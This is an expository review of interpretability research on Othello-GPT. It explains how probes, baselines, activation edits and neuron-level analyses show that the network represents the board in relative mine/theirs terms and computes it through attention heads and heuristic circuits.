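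Some choices of constants would get three of the four cases right, but training doesn't favour them. A black disc is mine on Black's turns and theirs on White's, so over a whole game it has $r=+1$ about as often as $r=-1$. The same is true of a white disc. Neither $r$ nor $s$ carries much information about $c$ on its own, so the linear probe with the lowest average loss gives both almost no weight. Its colour predictions are again close to random guesses, which should give an accuracy of about 74%.

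The measured values are close to that: about 75% for Nanda and colleagues, 75 to 76% for Hazineh and colleagues, and 74.5% for Garg. The small surplus probably arises because the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one more, and so tends to have more discs on the board. This makes the turn weak evidence about colour. Li and colleagues' linear probes did a little better, at about 80%, but this is still far from enough to read the board reliably.

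A nonlinear probe, by contrast, can compute the product with just two hidden units:

$$r\,s = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-s) - 1.$$

When the signs agree, one of the two ReLU terms equals 2 and the other is zero, which gives $+1$. When they differ, both terms are zero, which gives $-1$. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could therefore succeed by reading two linearly encoded features and multiplying them. The concern that a powerful probe does some of the computation itself applies only mildly here, because the probe supplied just the multiplication. The result of the harder computation, which discs have flipped, was already in the residual stream.

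If the stream holds relative colour in linear form, a nonlinear probe should have no advantage once the labels are relative. Garg trained both kinds of probe on the released model with about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original experiments used. With mine/theirs labels, the linear probe was right on 98.6% of squares and the nonlinear probe on 98.5%. With black/white labels, the nonlinear probe reached only 89.2%, as one would expect if it has to learn the multiplication from too few examples.

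The account also implies that a linear probe for black and white should work if $s$ never changes. On Black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" label the same pieces. Baldwin recounts in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that Nanda trained probes only on every other move when he first showed that the model represents the board linearly.

Baldwin also tested the assumption that the stream holds $s$ in linear form. In a separately trained Othello network, a linear probe for the next player to move was right more than 99% of the time, and the directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were nearly opposite. This shows that both factors of the product are available to a linear probe. It doesn't show that the network handles passes correctly, since counting moves gives the right player in most positions. If Othello-GPT also stored the product along a separate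 direction, a linear probe would find black and white easily, but the 75% scores show that it doesn't store the product this way.

### Linear in which description?

Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, and the later experiments reproduced their main pattern. But linear probes' failure to distinguish black from white squares did not show that the representation of the board is nonlinear. A representation is linear or nonlinear only relative to a description of the state, and the experimenter chooses that description when labelling the squares.

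Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with gravity. Suppose a network that predicts the motion of two bodies has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

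Taken too far, this would make the finding trivial. Any weighted sum of activations is linear in them by definition, so someone who can invent labels after the fact can always find some that a linear probe reads perfectly. The labels therefore need a justification other than the probe's success.

Under Othello's rules, swapping black and white throughout a game leaves every continuation unchanged, so a predictor of random games needs only relative colours (mine or theirs). The same relabelling works for all 64 squares, which would be a strange coincidence if it had nothing to do with how the network stores the board. Editing activations along the mine/theirs directions changes the predicted moves as expected, which is evidence that the network uses those directions.

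Relative colours also simplify the network's computations. For example, a unit might detect whether a move on A1 would trap a disc on B1 against one on C1. In relative terms, the condition is "A1 empty, B1 theirs, C1 mine", which a single weighted sum with a threshold can check. In absolute terms, there are two conditions, one for each player's turn, with the colours swapped.

The drawback is that a disc nobody touches switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. A network with a single running memory would have to rewrite the whole board after each move. A transformer doesn't have to, because it builds a new residual stream at every position in the sequence.

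Relative coding loses hardly any information about the board. It gives a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn the same label, but the turn can also be read from the network, and the turn and the relative colours together determine the absolute colours. Relative coding therefore shows how Othello-GPT stores the board, but very little about how much of the board it needs.

### Smaller and separately trained networks

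To test whether the result was peculiar to one network, Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers and either one or eight heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover relative colours from it. At a given layer, the probes did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers. A one-layer network therefore represents the board about as accurately as a deep network does after its first layer, with about six squares wrong based on the 9.2% error in the table above.

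However, a network does not always use the board that a probe can read from it. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation in their one-layer networks, the predicted moves did not change accordingly. Editing it in a network with four layers and one head did change the moves to match, much as in the full-size network.

Baldwin's network had the original architecture but was trained on 5 million random games, a quarter of the original number. It made legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Linear probes for relative colour classified more than 97% of squares correctly at each of layers 5 to 8, and accuracy peaked at layer 6. Nanda and colleagues had labelled black discs "mine" at every odd step and white discs "mine" at every even step. That rule fails after a pass, so Baldwin worked out the player to move from the game itself.

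The finding also holds when the rules change. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer networks on 20 million games each of ordinary Othello and several variants. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty read the board accurately in every case.

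The variant with disappearing discs is the most informative of these. In ordinary Othello a square never becomes empty again, so a probe can tell which squares are empty from which words have appeared in the transcript. Once discs can disappear, this no longer works, and the network has to compute which squares are empty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess models, where linear probes succeed with mine and yours and fail with white and black.

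### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions in the residual stream, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. The probe's design doesn't connect the direction for "C3 is mine" with those for "C3 is theirs" or "C4 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether Othello-GPT's representation of the board can be described more compactly.

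Their probe learns one vector $q_i$ for each square $i$ and one vector $g_k$ for each of the contents $k$ (mine, theirs or empty). A linear map turns the residual stream into a matrix $B$, and the probe scores each combination of square and contents by

$$\ell_{ik} = q_i^{\top} B\, g_k.$$

The vector for C3 is thus the same whatever is on C3, and the vector for "mine" is the same on every square. Once training has fixed these vectors, each score is still a linear function of the stream, so the probe is a more constrained linear probe and can't read anything an ordinary one couldn't. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per contents vector, it has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Both are right on about 99% of squares.

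Each contents vector needs at least two numbers for high accuracy. One axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "theirs". This matches the sign argument, in which a square is either empty or holds a disc with a sign.

The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. In a three-dimensional plot they form a saddle-shaped surface, with the rows in order along one curve and the columns along another. Li and colleagues had already seen a rough version of this grid in the weights of their probes. The 60 words in the network's vocabulary are arbitrary symbols, so it must have learned from the order of moves which squares are neighbours.

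Lee and colleagues also calculated the 192 ordinary directions from their factored probe. In the version with the longest square vectors, these were nearly identical to the directions of linear probes they had trained separately. The ordinary linear probes therefore read the board correctly, but their 192 directions are combinations of a much smaller set of parts that the squares share, so they are not independent.

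## What a probe score proves and what editing adds

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly, but this doesn't prove that the network computes the board. The moves determine the board, and the network receives the moves as input. Any activations that preserve the moves therefore also determine the board, and a powerful enough probe could compute it even if the network didn't. Van Duijn and colleagues raise this concern about the original nonlinear probes.

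### The input already contains the board

Information theory makes the worry precise. Let $M$ be the moves so far, $B$ the board and $X$ the residual stream at the last move. The mutual information $I(B;X)$ measures how many bits of uncertainty about the board disappear when we see the stream. The data-processing inequality says that processing cannot create information. The network computes $X$ from $M$ alone, so

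$$I(B;X) \le I(B;M) = H(B),$$

where $H(B)$ is the total uncertainty about the board. The equality holds because the moves determine the board. Garg credits Pimentel and colleagues with applying this inequality to probes in 2020. A network can lose information about the board or rearrange it, but it can't add any.

In fact a transformer almost never loses any. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different inputs almost surely give different final vectors at the last token. A map with this property is called injective. The proof goes roughly as follows:

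1. Take two different inputs and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights hit with probability zero.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two inputs. For example, an attention head can copy forward the first token on which they differ.
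4. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training preserves the result.

There are only finitely many inputs up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once. It can fail if, for example, two tokens have exactly the same embedding or the network uses non-smooth activation functions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions. Othello-GPT is a small network of the same family, so the theorem should cover it too.

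Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in their main search for collisions and found none. Their algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, but it used the activations at all positions. The researchers leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

For Othello, this means that the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce different residual streams, although they lead to the same board. It also means that, strictly speaking, Othello-GPT never discards any part of the board, so it is more useful to ask how much of the board it keeps in an easily readable form.

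The theorem also applies to a network with random weights. If a probe recovered the moves from such a network and then ran an Othello program on them, it would get every square right, but we would learn nothing about the network from its perfect score. The evidence has to come from how simple the probe is, how well it does against suitable baselines, and what happens when researchers edit the activations.

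### What untrained networks show

An untrained network is a natural baseline because its activations contain the information needed to work out the board, but it hasn't been trained to make the board readable. On such a network, the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues could do little more than guess the colours of the discs. Probes of that size, with that much training data, evidently couldn't work out the board from the scrambled record of the moves in the network's activations.

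Nanda and colleagues report a surprisingly low baseline, with linear probes getting only 34 to 37% of squares right on an untrained network. A linear readout can do better than this, since always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. The 71 to 73% that linear probes reached in the earlier experiment is a fairer comparison. Another of their baselines, which ignores the moves and guesses the most common contents of each square at each point in the game, is right 61.8% of the time.

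Limiting the probe to a linear map removes most of the worry that the probe works out the board itself. A weighted sum can't replay a game in which each flip depends on the results of earlier ones, but it can pick up simple regularities, for example that a disc just placed still has its original colour. A good baseline should account for such regularities, so that only accuracy beyond them counts in the probe's favour.

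### The board without flips

Garg provides such a baseline by asking how well one could predict the board without ever simulating a flip. The accuracy of this prediction is called the floor. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 1. The gap between them is the headroom, and the headroom score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

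A score of 1 means the probe recovers everything the flips add. A score of 0 means it does no better than the floor, and a negative score means it does worse.

Garg computed three floors, each from a richer summary of the moves:

- **Position:** the square and the move number.
- **Recency:** also whether one of the last four moves was on that square and who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
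- **Placement:** also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how long ago.

The placement summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. For each summary, Garg trained several kinds of classifier, both linear and nonlinear, and used the one that did best on validation games. The data consisted of eight positions from each of 1,000 random games.

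| Labels and probe | Probe accuracy | Score above position floor (0.62) | Score above recency floor (0.66) | Score above placement floor (about 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Black/white, linear | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |

The placement floor is surprisingly high. Someone who knew the rules for placing discs but not for flipping them could get four squares in five right. Much of this comes from empty squares, and on occupied squares alone the floor is only about 65%.

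The linear black/white probe does worse than a record of who placed each disc, so its score is not evidence of a world model, even though it is above the 46% that Garg uses as chance. As another check, Garg gave a linear probe both the placement summary and the network's activations. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for black/white labels and raised it by 18 points for mine/theirs labels.

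The linear mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of what the flips add, which is the strongest evidence that probing alone provides. A linear map is too simple to compute the flips, so the network must have computed them.

Garg trained the nonlinear probe on relatively few positions, which seems to be the main reason it scored only 0.45. The original nonlinear probes reached 98.3% accuracy, which would give a score of about 0.9 with the same formula and floor. That estimate is rough, because more data might also raise the floor.

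The floor depends on what the summary includes. Garg points out that including a rough rule of thumb for flips would raise the floor and lower the scores. None of these scores can show whether the network uses the board.

### Evidence without board labels

The experimenters trained all these probes on board labels they supplied. Two other methods look for structure in the activations without using labels at that stage.

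In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, on Othello transcripts and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. One version of the mapping procedure used matched vectors from the same points in 1,000 games. The other used no matched pairs and learned a map that made the two sets of vectors hard to tell apart. For random games, the average cosine similarity after this unsupervised mapping ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across pairs of models, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

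Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the method compares models with each other, not with a board. Two models could agree because both represent the latest move, the move number or the legal next moves. They are especially likely to represent the legal next moves in the final layer, which directly feeds the prediction.

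The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, they still chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time. Models that play rather badly can evidently be highly similar, so high similarity can't show that either model represents the board accurately.

In the paper's examples, the square whose embedding was most similar to that of the model's preferred move was also next to it on the board. This is evidence that the models learn the layout of the board, but it doesn't show that they track the discs.

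A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, from activations alone, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes how well these features match the board in Othello and chess models.

For Othello, the researchers used 1,000 games to find features with at least 95% precision, meaning that when a feature was active, a particular fact, such as "there is a black disc on C3", was true at least 95% of the time. They then used these to reconstruct the discs in another 1,000 games. The best autoencoder scored 0.95 on the F1 measure, which penalises both missing and invented discs. The same method scored 0.08 on an untrained network, and a linear probe scored 0.99.

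The features did less well on a second measure. For each fact about a square, the researchers took the single feature that matched it best, then averaged the F1 scores. The average was 0.52, compared with 0.99 for a linear probe and 0.27 for an untrained network. So the features contain information about the board, but usually not as one feature per disc. Several features together may cover the cases in which a square holds a black disc.

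The autoencoder finds its features without board labels, but researchers use those labels to choose which features to include in the reconstruction. This step can still only combine existing features by a simple rule, and its failure on untrained networks shows that the rule doesn't produce a board from just any activations.

### Editing the board with gradients

A probe may be able to read the board from a network that doesn't use it, which appears to be the case for the one-layer Othello networks. An intervention tests for use directly by changing the board that the probe reads and checking whether the predicted moves change to match.

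After the opening C5, C6, D6, White has two legal moves, C4 and E6. If we changed only the disc on D5, from black to white, White could also play B5, D3, D7 or F5, because each would trap a black disc against the new white one. So if the network uses the board that the probe reads, editing D5 from "theirs" to "mine" should increase the number of moves it predicts from two to six. The transcript has no token for D5, so this edit changes information that isn't explicit in the input.

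Li and colleagues carried out edits of this kind with their nonlinear probes:

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer, and take the residual stream $x$ at the last move.
2. Apply the probe and calculate its cross-entropy loss against the desired board $B'$, which differs from the real one in a single square.
3. Change the stream to reduce that loss, by repeating the step
$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$
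where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step.
4. Put the edited stream back, compute the next layer, and edit again. Continue to the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

This is the gradient descent that normally trains a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change.

The edit has to be repeated across layers because attention also draws on earlier positions in the transcript, which still carry information about the real game. In one example, an edit to C4 at the fifth layer was gone by the sixth. After further edits, the later layers stopped restoring the old disc. Editing five layers gave the best results. Starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, while starting very late leaves too few layers to compute the new moves.

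The score for an edit compares the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 positions where the edited board could occur in a real game, the average error was 0.12. The network's predictions without the edit had an average error of 2.68 against the edited board.

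Since both lists contain $N$ moves, every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per edit therefore means about six wrong moves per 100 edits. The method slightly favors the network because the number of legal moves determines how many predictions are counted. Lee and colleagues later avoided this by counting every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, and their edits also brought errors close to zero.

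A version of the objection to nonlinear probes also applies to gradient edits made with them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study interventions that translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, change a variable, and translate back. They prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which also lets a powerful probe compute the board. In their experiments, nonlinear translations reached 100% intervention accuracy on a language task even with randomly initialised models, which can't do the task.

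The theorem weakens the Othello result less than it might seem to. The usual search for such a translation rewards it for making interventions succeed, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce particular moves. But the theorem does show that a successful edit is stronger evidence when the edit is simple.

### Editing by adding a vector

A linear representation allows a much simpler edit. To turn a disc on D5 from theirs to mine, Nanda and colleagues add the linear probe's direction for "D5 is mine" to the residual stream:

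$$x' = x + \alpha\,w_{\text{D5, mine}}.$$

Here $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit involves no optimisation for each position. They made the same kind of addition at each layer and scored the results as in the earlier experiment. They also tested erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction for its square.

| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors after edit |
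|---|---|---|
| Gradient, flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Vector addition works as well as gradient editing, and better for erasing, where gradient editing had an average error of 0.11. This largely answers the worry about complexity, because the direction came from a probe that was not trained on legal moves, and adding it once per layer was enough to change the model's moves correctly.

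As with gradient edits, changing too few layers doesn't work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit. Or the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance, as some larger language models do.

A second linear copy of the board could also weaken an edit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test for one. The researchers trained a linear probe after layer 5, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique. The 33% is odd, since always answering "empty" should do better on an ordinary mix of squares. Still, the new probe should have found a second linear copy at that layer if there were one.

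Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once by adding their vectors, and errors stayed near zero. They tried many combinations of edit strengths for each test position, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength. Still, adding separate vectors probably wouldn't work at all unless the network stored the squares in a form it could combine.

### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues aimed half of their gradient edits at boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, including the one in the D5 example. Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one. Any reply by White flips exactly one disc, leaving three of each colour, and Black's next move must flip at least one white disc. After three moves, Black therefore has at least five of the seven discs, but the edited board has only four black discs.

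These edits matter because success on a reachable board has another possible explanation. The edit might make the residual stream resemble the stream from a different game that led to the edited board. The network would then make the predictions it had learned for that game, perhaps without representing the board square by square.

Training never scored a prediction from an unreachable board, because no legal game leads to one, so the network can't have learned that board's legal moves as a single unit. Yet the average error was just 0.06. The best explanation is that the later layers use a square-by-square code. They can combine "D4 is theirs", "D5 is mine" and "D3 is empty" to predict D3, whether or not the rest of the board could occur with those squares.

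Each unreachable board differs from a real position in only one square, though Li and colleagues describe these boards as far from anything in the training data. The legality of a move depends only on the lines through its square, and nearly all of those lines will have appeared in training, even if the complete board never did. The result shows that the network can combine familiar parts in a new way, as a square-by-square code should allow, but not that it could handle an arbitrary arrangement of discs.

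Erasing a disc is a further test because it always produces a board that is impossible at that point in the game. Each move in a transcript adds one disc to the original four, so after $t$ moves the board must have $t+4$ discs, and erasing one leaves $t+3$. The network still predicts the right moves for the edited board almost every time, so its later layers evidently don't need the number of discs to match the length of the transcript.

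Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares support a particular prediction. They changed the squares one at a time and measured how far the probability of the network's top-ranked move fell. They call the result a latent saliency map. In the synthetic model, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

The results closely match the rules of Othello. Suppose a move on A1 traps discs on B1 and C1 against one on D1. Changing B1 to the mover's colour makes the move illegal, unless it traps discs along another line. Changing C1 doesn't, because C1 can then serve as the far end of a shorter line. In line with this, the maps highlighted only the first of several trapped discs. When a move trapped discs in two directions, changing a disc in one of them did not remove the prediction, because the discs trapped in the other direction still made the move legal.

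In the championship model, many squares that don't affect legality also mattered. This makes sense for a model of human play, because a player's choice among legal moves depends on much more of the board.

### What edits leave open

Edits show that changing the represented board is enough to change the predicted moves, but not that every prediction depends on the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the whole board was readable with the first at which the predicted moves were correct. Late in the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the board became readable. Yet edits to positions after move 30 still worked, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may therefore use a quick method in its early layers and then refine the result with the board, or it may have several methods that contribute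 to the same prediction.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses. In networks trained on two versions of Othello, Chawla and colleagues edited the representation of the board in one game using probe directions from the other. The directions for ordinary Othello and for the variant in which trapped discs disappear were only moderately similar, but the ordinary directions steered predictions in the variant about as well as the variant's own. A direction probably only has to overlap enough with the right one to push the network's later layers past a threshold.

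The edits described here apply only at the last move, and the score covers only the next prediction, so they don't test whether an altered board would persist for the rest of the game. It might well not, because at the next move the network builds a new residual stream and can use information from the earlier, unedited positions.

An edit can show that the network uses a square only if that square affects the next move. Lee and colleagues kept only edits that changed the set of legal moves, since otherwise there would be nothing to measure. Many discs on a typical board could change colour without changing which moves are legal next. A linear probe can read those discs too, but these edits can't show whether the network uses them.

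## How the network works out the board in one pass

A program that followed a game of Othello would store one board and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. At each layer, attention reads the streams of earlier positions as the previous layer left them. Suppose the network built each board from the finished board before it, and let $d_t$ be the layer at which the board after move $t$ is ready. Position $t$ could read the previous board only one layer later, so

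$$d_t \ge d_{t-1} + 1.$$

Probes recover the board almost perfectly for most of the game, even though the network has only eight layers. If it needed a separate layer to process each move, eight layers would only be enough for the first eight moves, and the board after move 60 would need at least 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out. The network must therefore be combining partial results.

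### Occupied squares

Occupancy is the easy part, because the network only has to collect the words that have appeared so far. One attention step is enough. At move $t$, an attention head gives a weight $a_{ts}$ to each position $s$ up to $t$, and adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W x_s$$

to the stream, where $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$ and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. At the first layer, $x_s$ contains little more than the code for the move at position $s$. If $W$ turns the code for A4 into a vector that means "A4 is not empty", the head can pass this fact to every later position.

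Nanda and colleagues compared the vectors that first-layer attention heads write for each move with their probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. A probe that only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate immediately after it.

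### Heads that follow one player

Colour takes longer to work out, and many attention heads seem to specialise in it. Some heads attend almost entirely to every second position, so they read the moves of only one player. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own eight-layer network by what they attend to. The table gives the shares in per cent:

| Layer | My moves | Their moves | First or latest moves | Other |
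|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 49.2 | 24.2 |

Such heads suit relative colour coding, in which an unflipped disc switches labels after every move. A head that reads only positions an odd number of moves back can always swap the labels, and one that reads only positions an even number of moves back can always keep them, so each head needs only one fixed matrix $W$.

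Maar (2025) found in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that the attention weights hardly change between games. The heads apparently pick out a player's moves by their position in the transcript, which goes wrong after a pass. This may partly explain why Garg found more illegal predictions just after passes.

### Copying colours and marking flips

Maar proposes that these heads copy each square's colour from earlier positions, as the previous layer computed it there. Recent positions get more weight, and the signal is strongest from positions where the square has just flipped. The result is roughly the square's colour after its last flip. The MLP then has to add the effect of the latest move.

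In one of Maar's examples, the network had D3 as "theirs" at move 19 after the first layer. The second layer then made two changes:

1. Attention changed D3 to "mine", probably because it picked up a flip that the first layer had recorded at move 16.
2. The MLP correctly marked D3 as flipped by the current move and set it back to "theirs".

A single neuron caused the second change. A neuron here is one of the 2,048 units in a layer's MLP, and each one adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Judging by its weights, this neuron responds when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 traps a diagonal line of discs between it and C2.

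To test the copying account, Maar reduced the input of the attention layers to the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", plus an average stream. Over 64,000 games, the attention output gave the same colour as the real output on 81.8% of occupied squares. For some combinations of layer, move and square, agreement reached 97%. Maar calls the copying account a rough approximation of what the attention layers do. That seems right, since guessing between two colours would agree about half the time.

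Nanda and colleagues had found the "flipped" feature earlier. Their linear probe for the discs that the latest move flipped had an F1 score of 0.75 at the shallowest layer and 0.97 at the best one. They also edited the feature by subtracting a just-flipped disc's "flipped" direction from the stream. Measured against the board without that flip, the average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The feature therefore affects the predictions, though less reliably than colour does. About 29% of the errors remained, compared with 4% when they edited a disc's colour directly.

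A program that updates a board could naturally keep a record of flips, since the flips are the difference between one board and the next. A transformer can use this record for a similar purpose without a complete chain of updates, because later positions can use it to find the most recent information about a square. Maar also found that at each layer the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. This is consistent with each layer extending a partly finished board to later moves.

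For the network to work out the board in one pass, early positions have to compute things that only later positions need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this pre-caching and study how training can produce it in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. When a later position attends to an earlier one, training to reduce the loss at the later position also adjusts the computation at the earlier one. In a toy task where one attention layer had to build on another, networks couldn't learn the solution if the researchers blocked this training signal.

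### Legal moves before the board

Late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This starts at around move 30 and becomes more common as the game goes on, so the network can't always be working out the board first and then the legal moves.

The test for the board required all 64 squares to be right, which may be too strict because the legal moves may depend on far fewer. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two weaker requirements. One required 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable to be right. They still found many positions where the legal moves came before the board.

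They suggest that simpler rules become good enough late in the game. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be legal, so a rule that checks whether a square is empty and a few facts about its neighbours could often be right. The board probe also becomes less accurate near the end. The network might not need an accurate board by then, or it might fail to compute one and rely on shortcuts instead. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

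Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and suggested that the network may rely on "surface statistics" in late positions. But they edited only one layer at a time. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, and their edits still worked after move 30. They proposed that several circuits contribute to the same prediction, which explains both results better than a complete switch to surface statistics late in the game.

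The network may use yet another method for the first few moves. Its board and legal moves are sometimes both correct at the first layer, perhaps because there are few enough openings to memorise.

### A bag of heuristics

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, propose that the whole computation consists of many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Any one rule may be wrong, but together they usually give the right answer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

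The main example is a neuron in the second layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was the latest move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A neuron in the first layer enforces the condition on B4. It suppresses the rule by default, and attention heads switch that neuron off if B4 has appeared in the transcript.

The rule is a reasonable guess because a disc played on A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and all four squares then belong to the player who has just moved. But the disc on A4 may instead have trapped discs along another line and left B4 or C4 as "mine". The neuron then writes the wrong colour, and later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues saw the represented colours of squares switch back and forth across the layers in many games, as one would expect from competing rules.

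*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a detailed note on this example, offers the hypothesis, still to be tested, that many similar circuits build the board. The evidence is broader for the next step, in which the network uses the board to find legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. They found near-perfect detectors (F1 above 0.99) for 75.2% of these patterns among neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that responded to patterns for a single move.

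They also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. Such neurons could help because corner and edge moves are rarely legal early in the game but more often legal later.

A comment on the post questions the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over squares and directions, carrying out a long series of local checks. If the checks ran in parallel, as they must in a transformer, they would look like a bag of unrelated rules, but they would still amount to one algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

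This objection is strong for legality, where a complete set of pattern detectors would be the rule of Othello written out for every square. It is weaker for the A4 rule, because no correct procedure for flipping discs would ignore the colours of B4 and C4. That rule is a heuristic, though an eight-layer network may have no better method than guessing and then correcting the guess.

### Testing the rules neuron by neuron

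*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests how many neurons follow compact rules. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. In the sixth layer (layer 5 in the paper's zero-based numbering), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

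The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A more specific experiment tested whether the rules predict which moves a neuron supports. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one on a particular diagonal and one on a particular row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. They then compared positions where only the first pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the second did.

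| Effect on the legal move | First pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The effect is clearly larger for the pattern that the trees identify. But in more than 70% of cases the move kept over a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction. Some of these may be neurons whose rules are too complicated for the trees. A long line of trapped discs, for example, takes more than four questions to check.

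These results support the bag-of-heuristics account of how the network turns the board into legal moves, but they can't show that local rules computed the board. The trees take the finished board as an input, and they fit best in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network works out the legal moves. The paper describes the earlier layers as building the board in a more distributed way.

Maar tested the first half directly. Each candidate rule specified one of their discs, a direction, and how many of my discs to flip before reaching it. Maar looked for neurons that were more active when a rule applied. For each move, Maar then replaced the activity of all the other neurons with averages and checked whether the network still flipped the right discs.

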